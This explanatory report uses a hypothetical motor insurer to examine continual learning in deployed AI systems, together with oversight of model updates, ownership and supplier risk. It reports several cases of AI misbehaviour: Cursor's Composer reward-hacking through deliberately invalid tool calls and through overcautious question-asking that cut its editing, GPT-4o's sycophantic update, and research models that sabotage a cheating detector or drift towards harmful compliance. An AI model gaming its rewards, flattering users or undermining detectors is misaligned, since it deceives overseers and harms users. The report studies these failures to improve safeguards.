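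Cursor begins each cycle by collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. It turns users' responses into scores, so that an edit the user keeps counts in the model's favour and an annoyed reply counts against it. It then updates the weights, runs tests to look for lost abilities, and releases the new version if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Because the cycle is short, the model learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour, as in on-policy learning.

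Cursor measured the gains by giving different users different versions at the same time. With the newly trained version, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. If these are relative changes and users had been keeping 80 edits in 100, they would now keep about 82. The improvement is modest, but it comes from people doing their jobs. Some of the drop in complaints could be due to the shorter wait rather than better code.

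Composer also found ways to raise its score without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor had been excluding training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make an invalid request when it was likely to fail at the task, because the failure then didn't count. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures.

In another case, Composer began to ask more clarifying questions and put off risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Some questions are useful, but its rate of editing fell sharply before Cursor noticed and changed the scoring.

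An insurer's agent could easily learn to do the same. If it loses a point for a wrong payment but nothing for referring a claim to an adjuster, it can get a perfect record by referring every difficult claim. The insurer has to decide how many points the agent should lose for a referral.

Cursor had worked through a similar problem with Tab, its model for suggesting code as a programmer types. In 2025 it explained how to discourage suggestions with less than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and staying silent scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for making a suggestion is:

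*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

This is above zero only when *p* is more than 0.25, so the model does best by making no suggestion below that point. After this kind of training, Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Scoring can therefore produce sensible caution when the company knows how much caution it wants. Composer's work was more open-ended, and its excessive caution came from an unintended gap in the scoring.

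Cursor argues that real use helps expose such tricks, because users who want working code will complain. This is plausible for programmers, who often find out within minutes whether code runs. But insurance customers may not notice when they are underpaid, and they have little reason to mention being overpaid.

Few companies could copy Cursor's pace. The insurer handles 3,000 claims a week, or about 89 in five hours, and its adjusters would correct four or five of those. The insurer would probably have to collect corrections for weeks before an update was worth testing. It could change instructions more quickly, since a single well-explained error can justify a new rule.

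### From days of training to years of use

The methods have worked over short periods. Hübotter and colleagues' science and tool-use models trained for five hours each. Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills in a row. Cursor has shown that rapid updates can work in a commercial product, but its Composer model only came out in October 2025, so nobody can know yet how such a model will hold up after several years.

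Small losses could add up over that time. After SDPO training on programming, the average score on other tasks fell from 43.5 to 42.4 per cent. After GRPO training, it fell further, to 41.8. Suppose the insurer's model lost 1 per cent of its remaining ability at some rare but important task with each weekly update. After a year, it would have about 59 per cent of that ability left (0.99 to the power of 52). At a loss of 0.1 per cent a week, it would have 95 per cent. Real losses might level off, and practice on old examples could reverse them, but it is hard to tell from a test after a single update whether either would happen.

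The records may also get worse as people come to trust the system. Say the agent makes 90 mistakes a week and adjusters catch 60. The other 30 go into the records as correct decisions, adding up to 1,560 after a year. If the insurer trains on those records, the model learns some of its own mistakes as if they were company policy. The insurer could limit this by having adjusters recheck a random sample of old claims, including ones nobody questioned.

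The insurer will probably want to replace its model when a better open-weight one comes out, so a single model may never go through years of updates. The insurer's collection of corrections, rules and tests may instead be what keeps improving for years, with a series of models each learning from it for a while.

A system used for years would also need to forget some things on purpose. When the insurer changes its rule on old chips, the model has to drop the old rule but keep everything else it learned from the claims that applied it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a model could add skills and facts without losing others, but not whether it could replace a rule that had become wrong.

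## Whether tests and human approval catch bad changes

Tests and human approval both stop some bad changes to an AI system, but each misses some that matter. People grow careless when they have to approve many requests, and nobody can read a new set of weights to see what it will do. Tests can partly make up for these limits if they measure the right thing on enough cases.

### What approval guards against

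Dina compares Noeri's approval step to a code review, in which a second programmer reads a change before it joins the shared program.

At the motor insurer, the reviewer's main advantage is knowing things the records don't contain. Suppose the system finds that claims close two days sooner when the agent doesn't ask for photographs. It proposes dropping the request, which looks good on both speed and cost. The claims manager rejects the proposal because the manager knows that the photographs deter fraud. A test on past claims would have missed the problem, because the customers who made those claims all expected to send photographs.

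Approval also limits how fast the system can improve. If a careful review takes 45 minutes and the system makes 20 proposals a week, the insurer needs 15 hours a week from someone senior enough to reject a proposal. If the insurer wanted to match Cursor's several releases a day, it could hardly have a person study every version.

Software companies have already run into this limit. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes the bottleneck as having moved from writing code to reviewing it. Appajodu and Boyapati, in *Scaling Code Reviews*, report that the volume of code at Salesforce rose by about 30 per cent, and that single changes regularly ran to more than 20 files and 1,000 lines. *RADAR*, an online guide to a paper from Meta, reports that over a year the amount of code per change rose by 105.9 per cent and the number of changes per developer by 51 per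 cent. Together, these increases mean roughly three times as much code per developer to review.

### How carefully people review

The best figures on how people review AI proposals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which traditionally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic data that users approved 93 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, puts the figure at 97 per cent.

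Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If 97 per cent of the commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of them. A better test is to show people commands that are known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software blog, reports one such test in its account of the August change. The reviewers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which sorts commands into safe and dangerous, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance didn't drop as the session went on.

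Anthropic had reason to want these results because they support its decision to offer auto mode, which replaces most permission requests with automated checks. Anthropic says business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Still, the testers did so poorly that human review might look weak even in a much fairer test.

Users reject an agent's plans, which set out what it intends to do before it starts, far more often than they reject single commands. Hyrax gives a rejection rate of 39 per cent for plans. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch errors, because some may have wanted something different.

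Noeri's proposals come with explanations, so they seem closer to plans than to single commands. The insurer could probably review five substantial proposals a week better than fifty small ones. It should also be wary of relying on the explanations, since the system that proposed the change also wrote them and may have misunderstood why the change worked.

If the system does well, people will be more tempted to stop reviewing its changes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that people give it more freedom as they gain experience. This can be sensible, because experience teaches people which tasks are safe to hand over. But a manager at the insurer who has approved 200 good proposals will find it hard to read the next one as if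 it might be bad.

### What a reviewer can see of new weights

Approval seems to cover new weights, since Dina says a person approves changes to the models themselves. But the examples Wheatley gives don't include training, and Noeri hasn't explained what the reviewer would look at.

When the system proposes a new instruction, the reviewer can read it. But a low-rank add-on covering 200 of a model's grids could contain about 26 million numbers, which a reviewer can't check by reading. The reviewer could study the claims used for training, the test scores and a sample of the new model's answers, and so judge the add-on by how it was made and by some of its results.

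That may not be enough, because training a model on windscreen claims could also affect how it behaves elsewhere. Research on emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model a chosen set of open questions on other subjects, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

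The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for the flaws for use in a computer security class. That model didn't become hostile, so the flawed code alone wasn't the cause. The first model seems to have become hostile because the answers it was trained on were the kind a deceptive assistant would give.

Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's internal activity before and after bad training. They found that a pattern associated with morally dubious characters in ordinary text had become stronger. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore good behaviour. A company may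 therefore be able to fix the problem with little extra training, but only if it notices the problem.

Using a small add-on doesn't remove the risk. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models, some with as few as half a billion weights, on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In one case they used a single add-on made from grids only one number wide.

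Learning to cheat can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool 12 per cent of the time. Safety training based on ordinary chat made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. An insurer that interviewed such a model before approving it could easily find its answers reassuring.

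One remedy the researchers tried was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the bad behaviour mostly didn't spread to other tasks. This fits the result with the security class, because in both cases the model could learn the act without learning to be the kind of assistant that deceives people.

These researchers used deliberately bad examples or a model they had primed to cheat, so they haven't shown that an insurer's ordinary records would have the same effect. But those records might contain similar examples. If adjusters had routinely underpaid customers who seemed unlikely to complain, the insurer would be training its model on thousands of small deceptions. Someone reading the claims one at a time would probably see nothing wrong.

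### How agents became less safe without harmful examples

Agents can also become less safe without being given bad examples. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that improve by changing their models, memory, tools or workflow. Noeri's system changes much the same things.

They gave one coding agent a memory of strategies drawn from its own earlier work on software problems. They let another system rearrange its workflow to score better on programming exercises. Neither the memory nor the workflow was about security or harm. The researchers then asked each system to write malicious software:

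| Change | Result of harmful requests | Before (%) | After (%) | After a simple remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added memory | Agent refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Added memory | Agent complied successfully | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| New workflow | System refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| New workflow | System complied successfully | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The new workflow would have looked harmless to a reviewer. It produced three answers independently, then selected the best. The selection step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which is usually sensible for a programming exercise. But when the request was to write malware, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. The researchers added an instruction to consider safety when choosing. For the memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision. Both changes helped, but neither fully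 restored the system's original level of safety.

An insurer's agent will rarely get requests for malware, so the customer service experiments are more relevant. In one simulation, an agent kept records of its conversations and customers' ratings. It behaved normally for about 50 rounds, then gave a refund to a customer who had no good reason for one, and the customer rated it highly. By round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its behaviour on the test questions suddenly became much worse. That one bad lesson was apparently enough to cause the decline, but the timing means little because this was a single simulation with only ten test questions at each check.

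Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance, each of which made a tempting shortcut look successful. With these histories in memory, several leading models of the time, including GPT-5, took actions that would hurt the customer or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without them, none did. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so a real insurer should expect a lower rate. Telling the models to treat memories as references reduced the average rate of harmful actions from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

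Tools caused trouble when agents reused them in new situations. In one of 25 pairs of tasks, an agent might first build a tool to unpack an ordinary archive, then have to unpack one designed to overwrite part of the computer's system. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely on the second task 65.5 per cent of the time on average. At the insurer, a tool built to read invoices from trusted garages could cause similar problems once the agent used it on files from strangers. A person who approved the tool on the day it was built would have checked it too early to catch this.

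Agents also accepted dangerous tools from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn them into tools. Even the most careful model refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. Adding one sentence that explicitly told it to assess safety first raised its refusal rate to 69 per cent, but it still accepted almost a third of the malicious tools.

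Changes to the weights caused harm more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they invented, and all of them scored lower on safety tests afterwards, even though the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. The researchers checked one method every ten training steps and saw safety decline slowly over 200 steps. A separate agent that taught itself to use a computer lost its tendency to avoid phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

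An approval step that compares each version only with the last one can miss a slow decline, so the insurer should also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

### When users like a bad update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests and pleased the users who tried it. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, encouraged their anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

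OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. It had also added a training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was a reasonable signal to use because a thumbs-down usually means something is wrong, though people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

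OpenAI had tested the update on sets of prepared questions and in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The results of both were good. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

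The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Some reviewers had noticed the problem but couldn't put a number on it, and human approval failed. OpenAI has since said it will let such concerns block a release even when the figures look good. The insurer could adopt the same rule and let its claims manager reject a proposal that has excellent results but seems wrong.

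Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial on its own. An approval step like Noeri's, in which a person considers one proposal at a time, could miss problems that arise when changes combine. A reviewer at the insurer might approve a friendlier tone in March and a new score based on customer ratings in April. Together, these could produce an agent that overpays people to keep them happy. So the insurer has to test the whole system after each change, measuring, among other things, what the claims cost and whether the decisions followed its rules.

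### Telling an improvement from luck

Noeri promises to measure its gains on each customer's traffic, but that traffic varies from week to week, and the variation can easily be mistaken for progress.

Say the insurer's adjusters check 500 claims that the old version handled and find that 440 were correct, or 88 per cent. They check 500 different claims from the new version and find that 455 were correct, or 91 per cent. The standard error shows how much the difference between two such samples typically varies by chance:

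*standard error = √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 500 + 0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.019*

The improvement is 3 percentage points, about 1.5 times the standard error of about 1.9. A useless change would still produce a gain at least this large about 6 per cent of the time. The new version is probably better, but the evidence narrowly misses even the common 5 per cent standard, under which a useless change has a 1 in 20 chance of passing.

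Checking more claims would help, but the insurer would need about 1,300 in each sample to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement from 88 to 91 per cent at that standard. Together, the two samples would include most of a week's claims for an insurer that receives 3,000 a week, and adjusters would have to check every claim in them.

The insurer can often do better by running both versions on the same 500 claims. Most claims then don't help distinguish the versions, because both are right or both are wrong. If the new version corrects 20 of the old one's errors and makes 5 new ones, the net gain is still 15 claims, or 3 percentage points. But the standard error of that gain is now roughly the square root of 25, or 5 claims, so the gain is 3 standard errors. If the new version had corrected 45 errors and made 30 new ones, the net gain would have been the same, but the evidence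 would have been much weaker and someone would have had 30 new errors to investigate.

A system that proposes many changes creates a further problem. If it tests 20 useless changes at the 5 per cent level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent*

The system would then show the reviewer the change that passed, with a good test result and a plausible reason for it. The reviewer couldn't tell from this proposal that 19 others had failed. Noeri's customers should therefore ask how many changes the system tried.

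### Fresh cases, staged release and rollback

The simplest protection against lucky results is to retest the winner on claims not used to choose it. A useless change has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test, so its chance of passing both is 0.25 per cent. For 20 useless changes, the second test reduces the chance that at least one gets through from 64 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The insurer has to keep replacing the second set of claims, because if the system tests proposal after proposal on the same 500, it will gradually select changes that suit the peculiarities of those 500. The insurer could test each proposal on claims that arrived after the system made it. It would also need a permanent collection of rare and serious cases, such as suspected fraud or a badly injured driver, because a few hundred recent claims might include none.

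Testing on fresh cases doesn't help if the insurer measures the wrong thing. New users would presumably have liked the sycophantic GPT-4o as much as the first group did. Fresh cases would presumably also have missed the problem when Cursor's model learned to avoid risky edits, because its score didn't penalize leaving work undone.

Staged release limits the damage from whatever the tests miss. In the first week, the insurer might use the new version for 150 claims, 5 per cent of that week's total, and have adjusters check them all. If the change caused a serious error in 1 claim in 100, the adjusters would have about a 78 per cent chance of seeing at least one. For an error in 1 claim in 1,000, the chance would be only 14 per cent, so the insurer would need to keep checking some claims after the full release. It would also lose much of the benefit of staging if it moved from a small trial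 to every customer in two days.

To roll back to the previous version, the insurer has to keep the old weights, instructions and tools together, since an old model may not work properly with new instructions. If part of the system is a closed model, rollback also depends on the developer still offering the old version of that model.

A system that learns from its work is harder to roll back than ordinary software. A bad version may have added notes to the memory and decisions to the training records while it was running, and the restored version would learn from them unless the insurer removed those entries too. The insurer should also record which version handled each claim, so it can find the customers the bad version underpaid and pay them the rest.

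## What a company owns, and what ownership costs

A company that has a copy of every part of its AI system can keep running it after a supplier leaves. Noeri's customers could probably keep their data, instructions and open-weight models. They would lose any closed model that its developer withdrew, and if Noeri shut down, they would probably lose the software that makes the improvements. Owning more of the system reduces these risks, but only companies with a lot of similar work are likely to recover the cost.

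### Which parts would keep working

Dina reports that Noeri promises customers they will own their data and the workflows and models they build. The terms of Noeri's contracts are unknown, including what counts as a workflow and whether a departing customer gets everything in a form it can use. The motor insurer, for example, could own a tool that runs only on Noeri's servers and be unable to use it after leaving.

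The table assumes that the insurer has made its own copy of everything it can copy.

| Part of the system | If Noeri withdrew | If a model's developer withdrew the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and corrections | Still available | Still available |
| Instructions | Still work | Need testing with another model |
| Tools | Work unless they rely on Noeri's servers | Mostly still work |
| Orchestrator | Still works | May choose badly among the remaining models |
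| Open-weight base model | Still works | Still works |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Still works | Still works |
| Closed model, fine-tuned or not | Works if the insurer has its own account with the developer | Lost |
| Software that proposes improvements | Probably lost | Still works with other models |

The insurer will always have its claims, but Noeri's system may hold a more useful record of what the agent did on each one, which changes the system tried, and how those changes performed in tests. Without that record, a new supplier would have to repeat much of the work. The insurer should export the record regularly, not only when it wants to leave.

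The insurer has to keep the base model and any low-rank add-on it has trained. Storing them is cheap, but finding someone who can run them without Noeri's help may be harder.

An orchestrator is easy to copy too, but the one in *ToolOrchestra* couldn't make up for weaker models. An insurer could therefore own its orchestrator and still get worse results if a developer withdrew a model.

Other AI companies' contracts suggest that Noeri will keep the software that proposes improvements. Under Oumi's *terms of use*, which cover a service for building custom models, customers own the training datasets they create, but Oumi keeps its "base models, platform architectures, pre-existing technology, tooling".

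Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* are more favourable to the supplier. Cognition, which sells AI coding agents, owns the workflows it provides, including those it creates while serving a customer, along with "all improvements, enhancements, modifications, and derivative works". The customer keeps its own data. If Noeri's contract used similar wording, Noeri could own a tool that its system built for the insurer. Noeri promises the opposite, but the insurer would still want a contract that lists instructions, tools and trained weights by name.

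The insurer could also ask for escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the supplier's software and releases it to customers if the supplier goes out of business. Escrow would help only if someone other than Noeri's engineers could run the software.

Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, argues for a middle course, in which a company rents the model and owns the "harness", the software around it. The insurer would keep its instructions, tools and records and change models when it needed to. A chart with the article shows that the share of companies running three or more families of models rose from 68 to 81 per cent, so many companies already have another model to fall back on. The middle course seems the best choice for most companies. The insurer would regret not owning the weights mainly if training had taught its model something that nobody could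 write down as a rule.

### What licences and contracts allow

A company that has a model's files still has to follow the model's licence. Qwen3-8B, the small model used in much of the research by Noeri's team, comes with the Apache 2.0 licence. This permanently allows anyone to use, change and sell the model if they pass on the licence and its notices, although a user who sues over patents in the model can lose some of those rights. Many developers write their own, stricter licences.

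Amazon did so for Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and other work by agents, which it released on 1 December 2026. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), a company can use Ergo commercially, fine-tune it and sell the result if it includes the licence with every copy. But a company that hosts Ergo for others needs a separate contract with Amazon if its corporate group's revenue exceeds $20 million in twelve months. The insurer could use Ergo for its own claims without such a contract, but it would probably need one if it let smaller insurers send their claims to its copy.

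Amazon also requires human oversight, testing and notices to users when Ergo plays a part in important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. It says it did not design or test the model for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, so a company that builds such a system takes on the risk itself. The Act's list includes pricing health insurance but not settling motor claims. Deliberately removing the model's safeguards breaks the licence, and so does using one of the altered copies already circulating online, so the insurer should check where its copy came from.

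If the insurer used a closed model such as Claude, it would own every letter the model drafted for it but not the model's weights, even if it had paid to fine-tune them. Under Anthropic's *commercial terms*, a customer "owns its Outputs", and Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains the same clause for customers who use Claude through AWS.

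Owning the letters doesn't mean the insurer can train a model on them. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its services to train competing AI models. OpenAI had a similar rule for its outputs, with exceptions for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models and for classifiers that a company used only internally. So an insurer could have trained a small model on GPT-5's outputs to sort claims by type, but might not have been allowed to train one to settle them.

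It's unclear what "competing" means here. The insurer wouldn't sell its claims model, so it wouldn't compete with OpenAI in the ordinary sense, but the model would replace work that the insurer had been paying OpenAI to do. A company that wanted to copy the hospital-record agent in *ClinSeekAgent*, which learned from a closed OpenAI model, should get written permission first. Developers are still trying to stop unauthorised distillation. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) links to statements on the subject that Anthropic published in October 2026 and OpenAI in November.

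The insurer could avoid the problem by using its adjusters' own corrections, which belong to it, by using self-distillation, which doesn't need a closed model, or by using an open-weight model as the teacher. KIberblick notes that Ergo's licence has no rule about training other models on its outputs. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, gives Ergo's price on Amazon's cloud as $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. At those prices, having Ergo work through 3,000 old claims, with 50,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens for each, would cost about $195. The insurer would still have to check the cloud service's terms, and Ergo might be a worse teacher than the best closed model.

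### When suppliers cut off access

Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, was paying Anthropic for direct access to its Claude models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of that access, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for long-term customers. Windsurf had to find capacity through other companies and steer its users towards Google's Gemini. The OpenAI deal fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf that July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access.

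Both of Anthropic's reasons make commercial sense. Other companies should take the case seriously, because a developer can leave a customer without a model even when it behaves well. But Windsurf was unusually exposed, because it sold a coding tool that competed with Anthropic's own and seemed about to join a rival. An insurer has much less to fear on either count.

In the largest cut-off so far, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using the models, and the company couldn't work out its users' nationalities in time.

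The government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some agencies on 26 June. It then lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

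The motor insurer would have handled about 8,100 claims in those 19 days. If it had used Fable 5 as its leading model, at a full cost of 54p per claim, and had switched to a cheap model at 67p, it would have spent about £1,060 extra. With no other model ready, paying adjusters £10 a claim to do the work by hand would have cost about £81,000. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a customer that had tested its system on one of them could have switched that evening. Most of the protection therefore comes from having a tested replacement, which costs much less than owning a model.

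A replacement helps less when the insurer has fine-tuned the model it loses. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire its original GPT-3 models the following January, partly to make better use of its computing capacity. Customers who had fine-tuned those models had to fine-tune newer ones. Six months was reasonable notice, but they had to pay for training and testing again by a deadline OpenAI chose.

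OpenAI gave much less notice in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. It wanted a single system that would choose a suitable model for each request. Many users preferred GPT-4o's manner or had built routines around it. After they complained, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Businesses that called GPT-4o from their own software never lost access, so the insurer's claims system would have kept working as before.

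An open-weight model on the insurer's own machines would have kept working through all of these events. One on rented machines would have too, but the insurer would then depend on the cloud company.

### Where the base models come from

A company that owns its model still needs somebody to release a better one. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives a timeline of the most important open-weight models. All four from 2023 came from the US company Meta or the French company Mistral. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, nine came from Chinese companies and one from OpenAI. According to 观察者网's report on Menlo's 2026 survey, 89 per cent of US companies' spending on open-weight models goes to Chinese ones.

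Western companies have released more large models since then. The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters, in late October 2026. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Fried also lists Nvidia, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection as US suppliers of open-weight models.

The Chinese models still seem to be ahead. Ergo scores 38 on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. KIberblick puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 47, while Lambert puts it in the low 40s. Ergo came first or second among the open-weight models in Amazon's own coding tests, but Amazon left out the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Lambert still considers Ergo the best US open-weight model in some time.

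Some customers want an alternative to Chinese models because they worry about depending on China in the long term. In the same podcast, Lambert reports that Amazon's chief executive told investors about such customers. A Chinese developer can't switch off a model that the insurer has already downloaded, but it could stop releasing new ones, and the insurer's own government could restrict the use of Chinese models.

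US chip rules may also slow the Chinese developers down. They had been able to use advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more in the worst case, if it loses this access entirely. The rule is too new for anyone to know its effect.

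Amazon has a good reason to keep releasing models because, as Fried points out, it can give a model away and still earn money by running it for customers. Yet Lambert lists a July 2026 report that Amazon had shut its laboratory for artificial general intelligence, and few people expected Ergo to appear less than five months later. Lambert also asks whether licences like Ergo's, which require large hosting companies to make a deal, earn enough to keep such releases going. A company therefore can't count on a free successor to its model arriving on schedule.

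A shortage of new models would matter most to companies that need general ability close to the best available. An insurer could keep training a small 2025 model on its own records for years to handle windscreen claims. It would be at a disadvantage only if rented models became much cheaper or more accurate at that job.

### When ownership pays for itself

Owning a large model is expensive even when the model itself is free, because of the chips needed to run it. KIberblick reports that the smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or four of the newer GB300s. If a B200 cost $4 an hour to rent, eight would cost about $280,000 a year. If the insurer instead used Ergo through Amazon's cloud, with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per claim, processing each claim would cost 1.3 cents, or about $2,000 a year for its 156,000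 claims.

So the insurer would pay for its own copy of Ergo mainly to get privacy and control. Gupta, in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, finds businesses willing to pay for both. Amazon says it doesn't store customers' Ergo requests in its cloud or train on them, but the cloud can send requests from its European regions to data centres anywhere in the world. A European company that has to keep its data in the EU would need its own machines or a different host.

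Smaller models cost much less to own. A model that needs only one chip would cost about $35,000 a year at the same rate, or less if the insurer switched it off at night.

A company can estimate how much work it needs to justify ownership. If it rents, its yearly cost is the price per task times the number of tasks. If it owns, it pays a fixed cost, which covers engineers, testing, security and perhaps Noeri's fee, plus a smaller running cost for each task. The two totals are equal when:

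*tasks per year = yearly fixed cost ÷ (rented cost per task − owned cost per task)*

With made-up figures of $600,000 in fixed costs, 10 cents per task to rent and 2 cents to run an owned system, the company saves 8 cents a task and breaks even at 7.5 million tasks a year. That is 48 times the insurer's number of claims. Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

| Situation | Rented cost per task (cents) | Owned cost per task (cents) | Yearly fixed cost | Break-even (tasks per year) |
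|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10 | 2 | $600,000 | 7.5 million |
| Rented price halves | 5 | 2 | $600,000 | 20 million |
| Rented and owned costs both halve | 5 | 1 | $600,000 | 15 million |
| Owned system makes one more $10 error per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 3 | $600,000 | 8.6 million |
| Fixed cost falls by three-quarters | 10 | 2 | $150,000 | 1.9 million |

A fall in the price of renting a model is the greatest danger to a company that decides to own one. With 10 million tasks a year, the company would come out $200,000 ahead at first. If the rented price then fell to 5 cents a task, it would lose $300,000 a year, and it might not be able to cut its fixed costs quickly. Open-weight models can cause such a fall. Ergo is a free model that companies can own, but Amazon also rents it out cheaply, so its release makes both owning and renting more attractive.

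The formula leaves out the value of protection from a cut-off. If a company has a 10 per cent chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $1 million, owning the system saves it $100,000 a year on average. Subtracting that from the fixed cost lowers the original break-even point to 6.25 million tasks. A cut-off would cost far less for a company with a tested replacement, so this adjustment would be small.

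Noeri's best chance of making ownership affordable is to reduce the fixed cost. If its software did most of the engineers' work, and Noeri spread the cost of developing it over many customers, a company might pay $150,000 a year instead of $600,000. A company with 3 million tasks would then save $90,000 a year by owning its system, instead of losing $360,000. But the saving would depend on the improvement software, which is the part the company is least likely to own. If Noeri raised its fee by $100,000, the saving would disappear. The company could still leave and keep the system as it was, which would give it more bargaining power than a customer that only rents.

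## What continual learning offers scientific discovery

An AI system that keeps learning while it works on a problem can beat the best known answer, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. Choi and Guestrin helped show this in January 2026 with an open-weight model. Their method needs a computer to score thousands of attempts, which is practical for code but not for a new drug. The scores must also give partial credit, so the method isn't suited to mathematical proofs like those OpenAI's models produced later in the year.

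### One excellent answer

Dina reports that Noeri's plan for scientific work relies on smaller, specialised models to make the search for new molecules and proteins affordable. Noeri describes its approach as "teams of models that propose, test and refine".

In scientific discovery, a system's best attempt matters more than its average one. A chemist who wants to block an enzyme can accept 9,999 useless molecules if the next one works, whereas the motor insurer needs nearly all of its 3,000 weekly claims decisions to be right. Since no training set contains the answer the chemist is looking for, the system has to learn from its own attempts.

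### Training on a single problem

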